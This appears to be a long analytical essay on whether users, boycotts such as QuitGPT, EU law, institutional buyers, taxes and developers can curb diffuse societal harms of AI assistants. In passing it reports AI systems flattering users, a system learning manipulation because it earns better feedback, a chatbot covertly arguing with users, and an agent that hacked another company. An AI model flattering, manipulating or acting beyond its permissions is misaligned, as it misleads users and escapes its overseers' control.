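Leaving an assistant is easy for most people. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% regularly used different assistants for different tasks. Switching was even easier for the mostly technical users that *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed in late 2025, 82% of whom used two or more assistants. About 20% of those who paid for ChatGPT said they would move to a competitor if the price rose by 25%, and another 15% said they would stop using AI tools.

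Users' actual behaviour looks similar. *State of AI* (2026) examined usage on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models. Most users soon left any given model, though small groups stayed with the first one that solved their problem. ChatGPT's share of the assistant market had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May 2026, its first drop below half, according to Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026).

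Users find it harder to leave an assistant they have a history with. A participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for hobbies because it already had information about their passion for birds, and teaching another assistant would have taken too much effort. Other participants compared answers from several assistants to catch errors, which shows that people readily guard against a fault they know about.

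The reasons people give for being dissatisfied are nearly all private. Awan and colleagues asked users to name the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models and grouped 170 answers by theme. These are some of the ten most common themes:

| Complaint | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Invented facts or sources | 22.4% |
| Refusals and censorship | 15.3% |
| Forgetting earlier instructions | 10.0% |
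| Repetitive answers | 5.9% |
| Sycophancy | 2.9% |

None of the ten was about effects on other people. Repetition comes closest to homogenization, but these users meant that an assistant repeated itself to them, not that it gave everyone the same ideas. People who don't use chatbots also tend to give personal reasons for not using them. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, common ones were lack of interest and concerns about privacy and accuracy.

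These surveys can't show that people don't care about society. Asking people what frustrates them about a product invites personal complaints, and Pew offered non-users only five possible reasons. Zou's survey had a similar gap because its experiment had people choose between imaginary subscriptions, none of which promised less harm to society. People would pay about $11.20 a month to stop humans from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training, but the experiment couldn't measure whether they would pay to reduce harm to society.

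Zou's results on privacy suggest that concern alone has little effect. More than 80% of users worried about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on them. Those who knew used an average of 0.34 more privacy tools, out of a possible five, which was twice the difference associated with an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. The survey can't establish cause, because people who care about privacy may be more likely to look up the policy. Users can at least look up a privacy policy, but they have no way to check how much their assistant narrows a country's range of opinions.

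People do sometimes stop using an assistant over public issues, as when ChatGPT uninstalls jumped after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. But the deal was a single decision by a named company, and it made the news.

Switching assistants also does little to avoid a fault that most of them share. Cheng and colleagues found that models from several companies frequently endorsed users, so a user who left one flattering assistant could easily end up with another.

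### Faults users see, faults they enjoy and effects they can't observe

How well markets control a fault depends on how users experience it. Users punish a fault they can see, such as an invented source. When they enjoy a fault, such as flattery in a quarrel, a company that follows user ratings may make the fault worse. Regret can turn users against it, but only if they recognize what went wrong. Users give the company no signal about effects they can't observe, so whether those effects grow depends on what else users like.

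Users can come to punish a fault they once rewarded. In April 2025, flattery that had pleased individual test users became a public embarrassment within days. Research and journalism could turn people against other faults they enjoy by showing how those faults harm them.

Publicity is less likely to change people's behavior when the effects are on society. Röttger and colleagues' warnings had no reliable effect on writers, even though the warnings were about distortions of the writers' own views. People would have even less reason to change in response to a warning about a slight loss of variety in everyone's views.

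## Whether people would restrict together what they buy alone

Someone who learns that assistants are harming public debate gains almost nothing by quitting alone, but might still support a rule that made everyone cut back. If many people are in this position, their purchases are a poor guide to what they want for their society.

Two experiments, one on social media and one on AI for teenagers, found that many people wanted the product for themselves or their children but would have preferred that nobody had it. Neither experiment tested a harm spread thinly across society. People do sometimes punish an AI company out of concern for the public interest, as in the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT.

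### What it costs to leave TikTok

Economists often measure the value of a free product by asking how much money people would need to give it up. This assumes that everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students to put a price on three ways of giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks:

- **Leaving alone.** The student deactivates their account and everyone else stays.
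- **Leaving with others.** The researchers have offered to pay all the participating students at the university to leave, and the student decides about their own account.
- **No platform.** One decision deactivates the accounts of all the participating students, including the student's own.

To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that a computer would draw a random offer. Students whose price was below the offer would leave and receive the full amount, while those whose price was above it would stay. Overstating their price could therefore only make students miss an offer they would have liked. For the third option, students could also give up money to have everyone leave.

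| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to leave with others | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure, which is how much worse off a user would be if they left on their own, TikTok was worth $55 to its average user. Compared with having no TikTok on campus, it was worth minus $24. The two figures differ because the platform also affects people who don't use it. An average user who left on their own would miss what everyone else was sharing and be $79 worse off than if the campus had no TikTok. The usual measure counts not being left out as a benefit of TikTok. For Instagram, the same calculation puts someone who left on their own $53 worse off than if the campus had no Instagram.

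Students who already didn't use TikTok give a rough check on this. On average, they would have paid $65 for the others to leave.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap. When they asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they stayed, 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users mentioned a fear of missing out. A third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction, so the trap isn't entirely social. The researchers also ran the experiment with navigation apps, and students valued the existence of those apps, which suggests that the students weren't simply objecting to technology companies or reacting to the wording.

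The exact figures are less certain. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Answers also depended on the question, since 60% of TikTok users would pay for a four-week shutdown at their university but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. The shutdown never took place, because it required two-thirds of a university's students to join and too few did. Participants in the Instagram study had put the chance of reaching that threshold at about 45%, on average.

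The results also suggest that a voluntary agreement to quit would be fragile, because most people who joined it would have a reason to break it. Even when the researchers had asked everyone else to leave, about 70% of users still wanted to be paid to leave. A legal ban can have the same problem. A May 2026 brief from the Becker Friedman Institute reports that about one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 complied with their country's social media ban, but two-thirds would have had to comply for young teenagers to think it worthwhile.

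### Parents who would buy AI and ban it

Three of the same economists then helped test whether AI could create a similar trap. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports its two main experiments with 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

Parents said how much they would pay for their teenager to have a three-month premium subscription, worth $60, to a leading AI model. They gave a price for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. One in 100 parents would receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answers.

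The price rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. An increase in use from 20% to 80% therefore raised the price by about $11, or more than 60%.

In the first experiment, all the parents read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they are using it. About half also read that high school students with access to GPT did nearly 20% worse on quantitative reasoning when they later took a test without it. On average, these parents came to expect that AI would harm students' thinking skills, while the others still expected it to help. The warning had almost no effect on what they would pay, but it made them more likely to want a ban:

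| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected effect of AI on thinking skills | Positive | Negative |
| Would prefer that no student was allowed to use AI | 44% | 57% |

Parents might have paid more in the high-use cases because they took AI's popularity as a sign of quality. To check, the researchers told some parents that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and others that 80% did. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how good they thought the product was or in whether they wanted a ban. This suggests that popularity put pressure on parents without improving their opinion of AI.

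Parents' own explanations only partly support this. Among those who favoured a ban but let their teenager use AI, the most common type of answer was worry about their child falling behind, but only about 20% gave it. When asked directly in a smaller follow-up survey, a majority said they wouldn't let their child use AI if other children didn't.

The experiment compares a price backed by real money with an opinion given with no money at stake. A parent who supports a ban in a survey might vote against it after a school explains what it would involve. About half of the people who started the main experiments failed a question about how the pricing worked and could not continue, so the results cover only parents who understood it. When a second experiment left out the sentence about AI's benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more, but the effect was still small.

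### From a child's maths to public debate

The million users in the hypothetical example are also in a product market trap, because anyone who quits is still harmed by everyone else's use. But harms to public debate or shared knowledge differ in important ways from those in these experiments.

The parents' prices barely changed even though the harm would have fallen on their own child, so warnings about harm to public debate should affect private demand even less.

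The parents, however, feared losing a competition, and many users of assistants aren't competing. A person who asks for a recipe or an explanation of inflation would lose only convenience by stopping, so concern for society might influence them more. Job applicants are closer to the parents' position. So are residents writing to the council about the bypass, because someone who sends a plain letter seems less concerned when the neighbours' letters are polished.

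It's also unclear whether people would support restrictions to prevent a diffuse harm. The warning about quantitative reasoning described a specific harm that is easy to picture. Parents who would ban AI to protect their children's maths skills might not ban it to protect the range of arguments that a council hears.

The pricing method would also miss many of these harms. Students know how it feels when friends are talking about a video they haven't seen, but a resident who doesn't know that local debate has narrowed can't include that loss in a price. A mistaken belief could instead inflate the price. One short warning was enough to change what parents expected AI to do, and it might have worked just as well if it had been false. These prices measure what people want given what they believe, so they can't establish whether a harm exists.

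### Worrying about AI while using it

There is a similar split between what Americans think of AI in general and whether they use it. Surveys regularly find that more Americans are concerned than excited about AI, according to TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026). Yet 49% of American adults were using chatbots by June 2026, up from 33% two years earlier. The article suggests this is hypocritical, and quotes Cyrus Beschloss, head of the data marketplace Verb, who says that people who call themselves anti-AI are using it.

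If other people will use AI anyway, a person could consistently use it to keep up and still want a rule that limits everybody, as the parents show.

But the surveys don't show that most critics think this way. Their worries range from lost jobs to human extinction, and someone could want AI companies to slow down without wanting to lose ChatGPT. Beschloss doubts that critics would choose to shut down data centres if it meant giving up their chatbot. That choice is close to the third one in the TikTok experiment, and a similar experiment could test whether critics would make it.

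Survey answers about restricting a product can also be easy to give. In another part of their social media study, Bursztyn and colleagues found that 91% of iPhone owners would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year, but none of these owners had to give anything up to say so.

### The QuitGPT boycott

Early in 2026, activists opposed to the Trump administration and its immigration enforcement started QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to stop using or paying for ChatGPT. One of their main reasons was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political group supporting Donald Trump. Another was that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

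Early figures for the size of the QuitGPT campaign varied widely. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported 17,000 pledges to cancel subscriptions, while Futurism reported more than 700,000 supporters, a figure from the campaign.

The boycott grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon after its rival Anthropic had refused one. The dispute was partly about surveillance of Americans. Lee (2026), of the app analytics company Sensor Tower, estimates in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that almost four times as many people in the United States uninstalled ChatGPT's app on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. Anthropic's Claude went to the top of Apple's US app chart the same Saturday.

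By 2 March, QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). The claim later rose to 2.5 million, a number that combined people who had cancelled, people who had pledged to stop and people who had only shared the news (FOX 13 News, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*). Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

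The surge in uninstalls lasted for weeks. It peaked in the week of 9–15 March, at roughly 200% above the app's average, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Futurism reports that uninstalls in April were still 132% higher than a year earlier, down from 413% in March. Some of that increase reflects ChatGPT's larger number of users. The campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June, and Caswell (2026) described it as a youth-led movement in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

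### What the boycott achieved

OpenAI changed the deal within days, and by 3 March it was adding language that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the agreement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

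The timing suggests that the public reaction mattered, though it doesn't show how much of the pressure came from people deleting the app. OpenAI kept the contract, which many of the protesters wanted it to drop.

A lasting effect on OpenAI's business is harder to find. On the first weekend, ChatGPT had only about 2% fewer daily users in the United States than the previous week. In May its app passed one billion monthly users worldwide, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion App Users As AI Trust Concerns Persist* puts its growth over the year at 62%. Many people also seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in the first three months of 2026 were spending only 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later, according to The Daily Star's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly active users, data shows*.

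ChatGPT lost market share. Claude's share of the US market rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May, and Sensor Tower says many people who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude. But Google's Gemini was gaining too, helped by its place on Android phones, so ChatGPT would probably have lost some share without a boycott.

### An event, a culprit and somewhere else to go

QuitGPT is good evidence that users respond to more than their own experience of a product. People deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal even though it worked as well as before. The #Keep4o protesters, by contrast, mostly wanted back something they had lost, such as a work tool or a companion.

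The boycott also suggests what gets people to do this. QuitGPT had named its culprits and listed its complaints weeks before the deal, but uninstalls surged only when there was sudden news. As in the protests over GPT-4o, people could then blame one company and ask for a simple remedy, which here was to change or cancel the contract. They could also move to a competitor that had publicly refused to do the same.

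The organizers deliberately chose a single target. According to the campaign site Resist and Unsubscribe, QuitGPT's team believes that the most effective boycotts have been "narrow and easy". A LinkedIn post quoted in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* compares the campaign to the Montgomery bus boycott, which targeted one bus company in one city. But the Black passengers who boycotted Montgomery's buses suffered segregation themselves every day, whereas few people could say with confidence that an assistant had narrowed the range of opinions around them.

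One boycott can't show that an event and a culprit are always necessary, but it gives some idea of which diffuse harms might provoke another. Users might boycott a company if a leaked document showed that it had secretly told its assistant to favour one side of an election. They would be less likely to do so if the same bias had emerged by accident in every leading assistant, because there would be no event to react to and no culprit to blame.

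And someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude has punished OpenAI, but still writes to the council with an assistant's help.

### Whether one person's share matters morally

A user with almost no self-interested reason to give up an assistant might still have a moral one. Philosophers disagree about whether people have such a reason when their own contribution to a harm is too small to notice.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that slightly increases the electric current through every victim. No single press makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

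Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), tried to explain the wrong through each person's own effect. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so its expected effect is one chicken. Kagan thought the torturers' case was similar. If the victims start without pain and end in agony, some press must change how they feel, and any torturer's press might be that one.

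Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that there may be no such press. Taking grains from a heap of sand eventually leaves no heap, although no particular grain seems to make the difference, and pain might be similar. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argued that people can still have a reason to act, because an act can help bring about a good result even if the result doesn't depend on it, as long as the result might not happen because too few people act that way.

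Some uses of assistants don't raise this puzzle because each has a tiny but real effect, as one more polished letter does in the invented consultation. The puzzle is harder for harms like dull public debate, where perhaps no single use makes debate any duller.

On Parfit's view, a user would consider the harm that all users do together. On Kagan's, the user would consider the chance that this use makes a difference and how large that difference would be. On Nefsky's, the user would consider whether restraint could still help, so the reason for restraint might disappear if nothing users did could prevent the harm.

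On any of these views, the benefits of using an assistant could outweigh the reason to abstain. If assistants make the public better informed, similar arguments give people a moral reason to use them more. Someone who is unsure about abstaining alone may have a stronger reason to support a common rule, because others who follow it would make the same sacrifice.

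## What law, institutional buyers and developers can do in users' place

A common rule needs someone to make and enforce it. Some people agree with the pessimists that individual customers have no reason to punish diffuse harms, but think collective decisions can still check them. For example, much of the progress against factory smoke came from laws and very little from shoppers.

Whoever acts in users' place has to be able to detect the harm, have a reason to act on it, and avoid causing more damage than they prevent. None of the candidates does all three well. Developers can see the most, but each risks losing customers by acting alone. Governments can force a change, but they have an interest in what their citizens think.

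### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
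- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Manipulation can count even if nobody intends it. One example in the guidelines is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they get better human feedback, which is close to how an assistant might learn to flatter. But manipulation that is "merely incidental" doesn't count if the company has taken appropriate precautions.

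Most diffuse harms would fail to meet several of these conditions. A resident who asks an assistant to polish a letter about the bypass gets what they asked for. Even a biased answer would have to do more than slightly influence its reader, because the guidelines exclude "minor or negligible impacts". The test they set is the effect on an average member of the affected group, and they include no method for adding up slight effects on millions of people. The chatbot that covertly argued with its users for eight weeks might count as manipulative, but it barely changed their opinions.

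The last condition is also hard to meet. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and mention broader societal harm only as a possible addition.

The ban removes one obstacle that Smuha identified, because anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, even if they have lost nothing themselves. But these authorities work country by country, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision and enforcement as highly fragmented.

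The thresholds are high for a good reason. Almost any answer about politics might shift someone's opinion slightly, so a ban on slight influence could cover every assistant that discusses politics.

### The rules on systemic risk

The AI Act also has rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations is in this group. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply.

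Homogenization and biased editing probably don't qualify as systemic risks under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission. The chapter includes "risks to society as a whole" among its types of risk, mentions democratic processes, and treats a large number of users as a possible source of risk. But a systemic risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models', and much weaker models cause both of these harms. GPT-3.5 made people's writing more uniform, and the small model Gemma 3 12B shifted the opinions in people's posts.

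The chapter lists four risks that every developer who signs must consider. The one closest to diffuse harms is harmful manipulation, which the chapter defines as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, but an unplanned bias is hard to describe as strategic. A developer could add diffuse harms to its own list of risks, but has no clear obligation to do so.

Tsirtsis and colleagues examined how other parts of the law apply when AI changes the opinions in people's posts, and concluded that such edits are problematic but legal. Developers must document how they test their models, but it isn't clear that they must test for this kind of bias. The Act treats AI intended to influence votes as high-risk, but a writing tool isn't intended for that. A duty to label AI-generated text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has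 reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able under the Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Tsirtsis and colleagues' description of the Act as not yet in force is therefore out of date. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the Commission's AI safety unit.

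The first test of these powers concerns incidents at AI companies, not public opinion, as Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stan notes that an OpenAI agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face only days before the powers began. A small team has good reason to start with incidents like that, because they have a date and a victim. QuitGPT's supporters also responded to a sudden event, so regulators may be no quicker than users to act on a slow decline.

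### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, is better suited to diffuse harms. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and this duty doesn't depend on showing that a particular user suffered significant harm.

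The Digital Services Act's additional duties now partly cover ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and it must comply with those duties by January 2027, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The decision named no other assistant, but an assistant built into a large platform, such as Grok on X, may fall under that platform's duties.

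The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations involve no web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission hasn't decided whether to do so. Its decision may determine whether the law covers uses that need no search, such as polishing a letter to the council.

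The DSA could also help outsiders detect these harms. Approved researchers can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and the company must undergo independent audits. AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right of access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites and so reduce media diversity.

Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would treat biased edits as a systemic risk, partly because nobody has shown that the edits affect civic discourse or voting. They wrote about platforms and don't discuss ChatGPT's designation. Access to data could help researchers look for effects on discourse and voting, but they would have to combine records of conversations with surveys to learn what users believed a year later, or how neighbours who never used ChatGPT were affected.

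OpenAI will also write its own risk assessment and could describe the risks narrowly. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform has withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body that would give researchers data.

### Governments and schools as buyers

A large buyer is in a stronger position than a single user. A developer will notice if a large buyer leaves, and the buyer can write its demands into a contract. The buyer also sees what many people produce with an assistant. A school that marks 200 essays can tell if they all make the same argument, while each student sees only their own essay.

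The US government tried to use its buying power in July 2025, when President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the developer broke these terms, the developer pays for removing the model.

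The order covers only models the government buys, but it could also affect the models other people use if developers prefer to maintain one model for everyone. Optimists about markets similarly argue that businesses pay for accuracy and the public then gets it too.

Still, the order covers few of the harms in question. It prohibits intentional bias, but the biases that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured appeared even though the researchers had told the models to preserve the writer's meaning. The order also doesn't protect variety, since a neutral model could give every resident the same three considerations about the bypass.

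The order also shows a risk of relying on a government buyer, because the government that demands neutrality also decides which ideas depart from it. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. A later administration could keep the same contract terms and substitute an example from the opposing political side.

Schools have a different reason to act together. The parents who would buy AI for their own child but ban it for everyone feared their child would otherwise fall behind. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025) concludes that measures aimed at individual parents therefore probably won't be enough, and that educators, parents and school boards could coordinate instead. If a whole class writes its essays by hand, no student falls behind classmates who use AI.

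A school acting alone would still face a smaller version of the problem, because its students compete with those of other schools for university places. A school board or an examination authority can deal with this better, for example by having all students write part of their coursework under supervision. Neither can stop students from using an assistant at home. The rule could also mean giving up real benefits to prevent a harm that turns out to be small, so it would be sensible to try it in some schools first and compare results.

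A council that finds residents' letters hard to interpret could also buy a writing tool for residents to use. The tool would ask how strongly each person feels and keep their wording where it can. Unlike an ordinary assistant's customer, the council benefits directly from letters that represent their writers accurately. But residents might not trust a tool supplied by the body they are criticizing, and anyone could exaggerate how strongly they feel.

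### Taxing a harm that is hard to measure

In principle, a tax should equal the harm each use does to other people, so that users or companies take that harm into account. It doesn't require anyone to decide what an assistant should say.

In the example of a million users, each person gains 10 units from the assistant, and their use does 20 units of harm to society in one version and 2 in the other. Suppose the government charges each user a tax equal to its estimate of the harm their use does, then divides the revenue equally among everyone. The table shows how much better or worse off each person is than if nobody used the assistant.

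| | Tax of 20 | Tax of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True harm is 20 | Everyone quits: no gain or loss | Everyone stays: 10 worse off |
| True harm is 2 | Everyone quits: no gain or loss | Everyone stays: 8 better off |

The tax gives the right result only when the estimate is roughly right. If the true harm is 2, a tax of 20 deprives everyone of a gain of 8. If the true harm is 20, a tax of 2 raises some money and changes nothing else.

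A tax on the harmful feature requires less information, because the government would need to know which assistant caused the harm but not how large the harm was. In the same example, a rival assistant did no social harm but was less convenient by 0.01. A tax of slightly more than 0.01 on the harmful assistant alone would make everyone switch to the rival, whether the harm was 20 or 2.

That is difficult for diffuse harms. Faivre and Cen say that when governments can't measure a harm, they tax something that stands in for it, such as electricity use or the amount of text a model processes. A poor substitute can leave the harm untouched or discourage useful activity. If a tax depended on the amount of text, a company whose assistant preserved the resident's own wording would pay as much as one whose assistant made every letter sound alike, so the tax would give companies no reason to change.

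Faivre and Cen don't list homogenization as an externality, and the existing measures they describe have other aims. For example, Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

Taxes can also pay for oversight, and a tax for that purpose doesn't require a precise estimate of the harm. Faivre and Cen cite the fees that American tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation. For comparison, the 2026 US budget included up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's body for testing AI models. A modest tax on AI companies could fund years of research into public opinion and shared knowledge, as long as the law reserved the money for it.

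### Limiting how accurate advice can be

A more unusual remedy comes from Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, in which very accurate personal advice discourages learning. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes it as a temporary moratorium on AI that gives such advice while the public rebuilds its knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy.

The table applies this to the earlier worked example, starting after very accurate advice (τ = 8) has reduced successful decisions to 28%. The cap holds accuracy at τ = 1, and the moratorium lasts one period, which is one generation of decision-makers.

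| Period | No policy | Cap only | Moratorium, then cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 23% | 19% |
| 2 | 28% | 39% | 49% |
| 3 | 28% | 50% | 56% |
| 4 | 28% | 57% | 61% |
| Long run | 28% | 65% | 65% |

Both policies make the first generation worse off and benefit only later generations. In this example, the moratorium speeds up a recovery that would happen anyway. A moratorium matters more if knowledge has fallen below a tipping point, because a cap alone might then not restart learning.

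Few governments would find the cap easy to defend. Its best level depends on how much people cut back on learning and how quickly facts go out of date, and nobody has measured either well enough to choose a number. A patient who got worse advice because of the cap would be an identifiable victim, while the people it helped might be children. Users would also have a strong private reason to evade it by using a foreign or downloaded model.

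A safer option in the same model is to pool knowledge better, through public forums, open repositories and professional networks, which the initiative says unambiguously makes people better off. A government could pay for these without making anyone's assistant worse. When an assistant solves a new programming problem, its developer could also offer to publish the solution with the user's permission.

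### What developers promise

Developers can detect some of these harms more easily than anyone else because they can analyze millions of conversations that no user or regulator sees together. For example, a company can count how often its assistant gives the same three considerations about a subject.

The leading companies also say they care about such effects. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, favours "independent thinking over reliance on Claude" and warns against "a homogenization of views". It says Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints".

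These principles are close to what critics ask for, but they are hard to check. An assistant could give every resident the same fair and balanced answer about the bypass, and an observer would have to compare thousands of conversations to notice that the answers were the same.

A company that follows the principles may also lose users, since fewer writers preferred the AI's paragraphs once Röttger and colleagues had made them less exaggerated. If only one company made this change, some of its users might move to a competitor, where the harm would continue. The company would then have lost money for very little public benefit, so developers have a collective-action problem of their own.

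The developers' problem should be easier to solve than the users'. The EU's safety chapter was written on the assumption that its rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, which is few enough for each to notice what the others do. Olson expected small groups to cooperate more readily for this reason. However, an agreement between competitors to offer a less appealing product could break competition law, so a regulator's rule may be safer for them. Such a rule wouldn't bind people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

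Companies may be able to make some improvements with little sacrifice. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, the models that people liked best had much the same influence on opinion as the others, so a company might be able to change an assistant's influence without making it less enjoyable. The bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion came mainly from one instruction, which X could delete. Tsirtsis and colleagues also note that LinkedIn withdrew its tool for improving users' posts in 2026, after more than two years, though they don't say why.

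If users don't notice such changes, a company could also use them to push opinion in a direction it prefers.

### Who decides what counts as bias

Anyone with the power to correct public opinion could also use that power to steer it. This is probably the most serious objection to the third position, and it applies to companies as much as to governments. A regulator who must protect the variety of opinion has to decide which opinions deserve protection. Few people want an assistant to help preserve belief in a flat Earth, but many would object if the regulator put their own minority view in the same category.

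Whoever told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives" may have meant to correct a bias, but the instruction introduced another. A government could make the same mistake with every assistant in the country at once, and users would have no assistant with different instructions to compare them with.

One partial answer is to judge how an assistant influences people without deciding in advance what they should believe. Hewitt and colleagues do this by comparing AI's influence with that of deliberative polls, and they propose using DeliberationBench to keep monitoring new models. People on opposite sides of a tax debate could accept the comparison before they knew which side it would favour.

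The standard still depends on who organizes the polls, and Hewitt and colleagues say the ideal of deliberation behind them comes from Western liberal democracy. They also advise against training models to match the polls. A model might move people's opinions in a different direction from the polls because it gave them better information, and training could then remove something useful. They recommend that researchers investigate large differences case by case and treat those that benefit the model's own developer as especially concerning.

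Monitoring how much assistants shift opinion is less dangerous than correcting the shift. When a public body publishes its findings with its data and methods, people on every side can dispute them. If it can also order companies to shift opinion back, whoever controls the body has a reason to influence what it finds.
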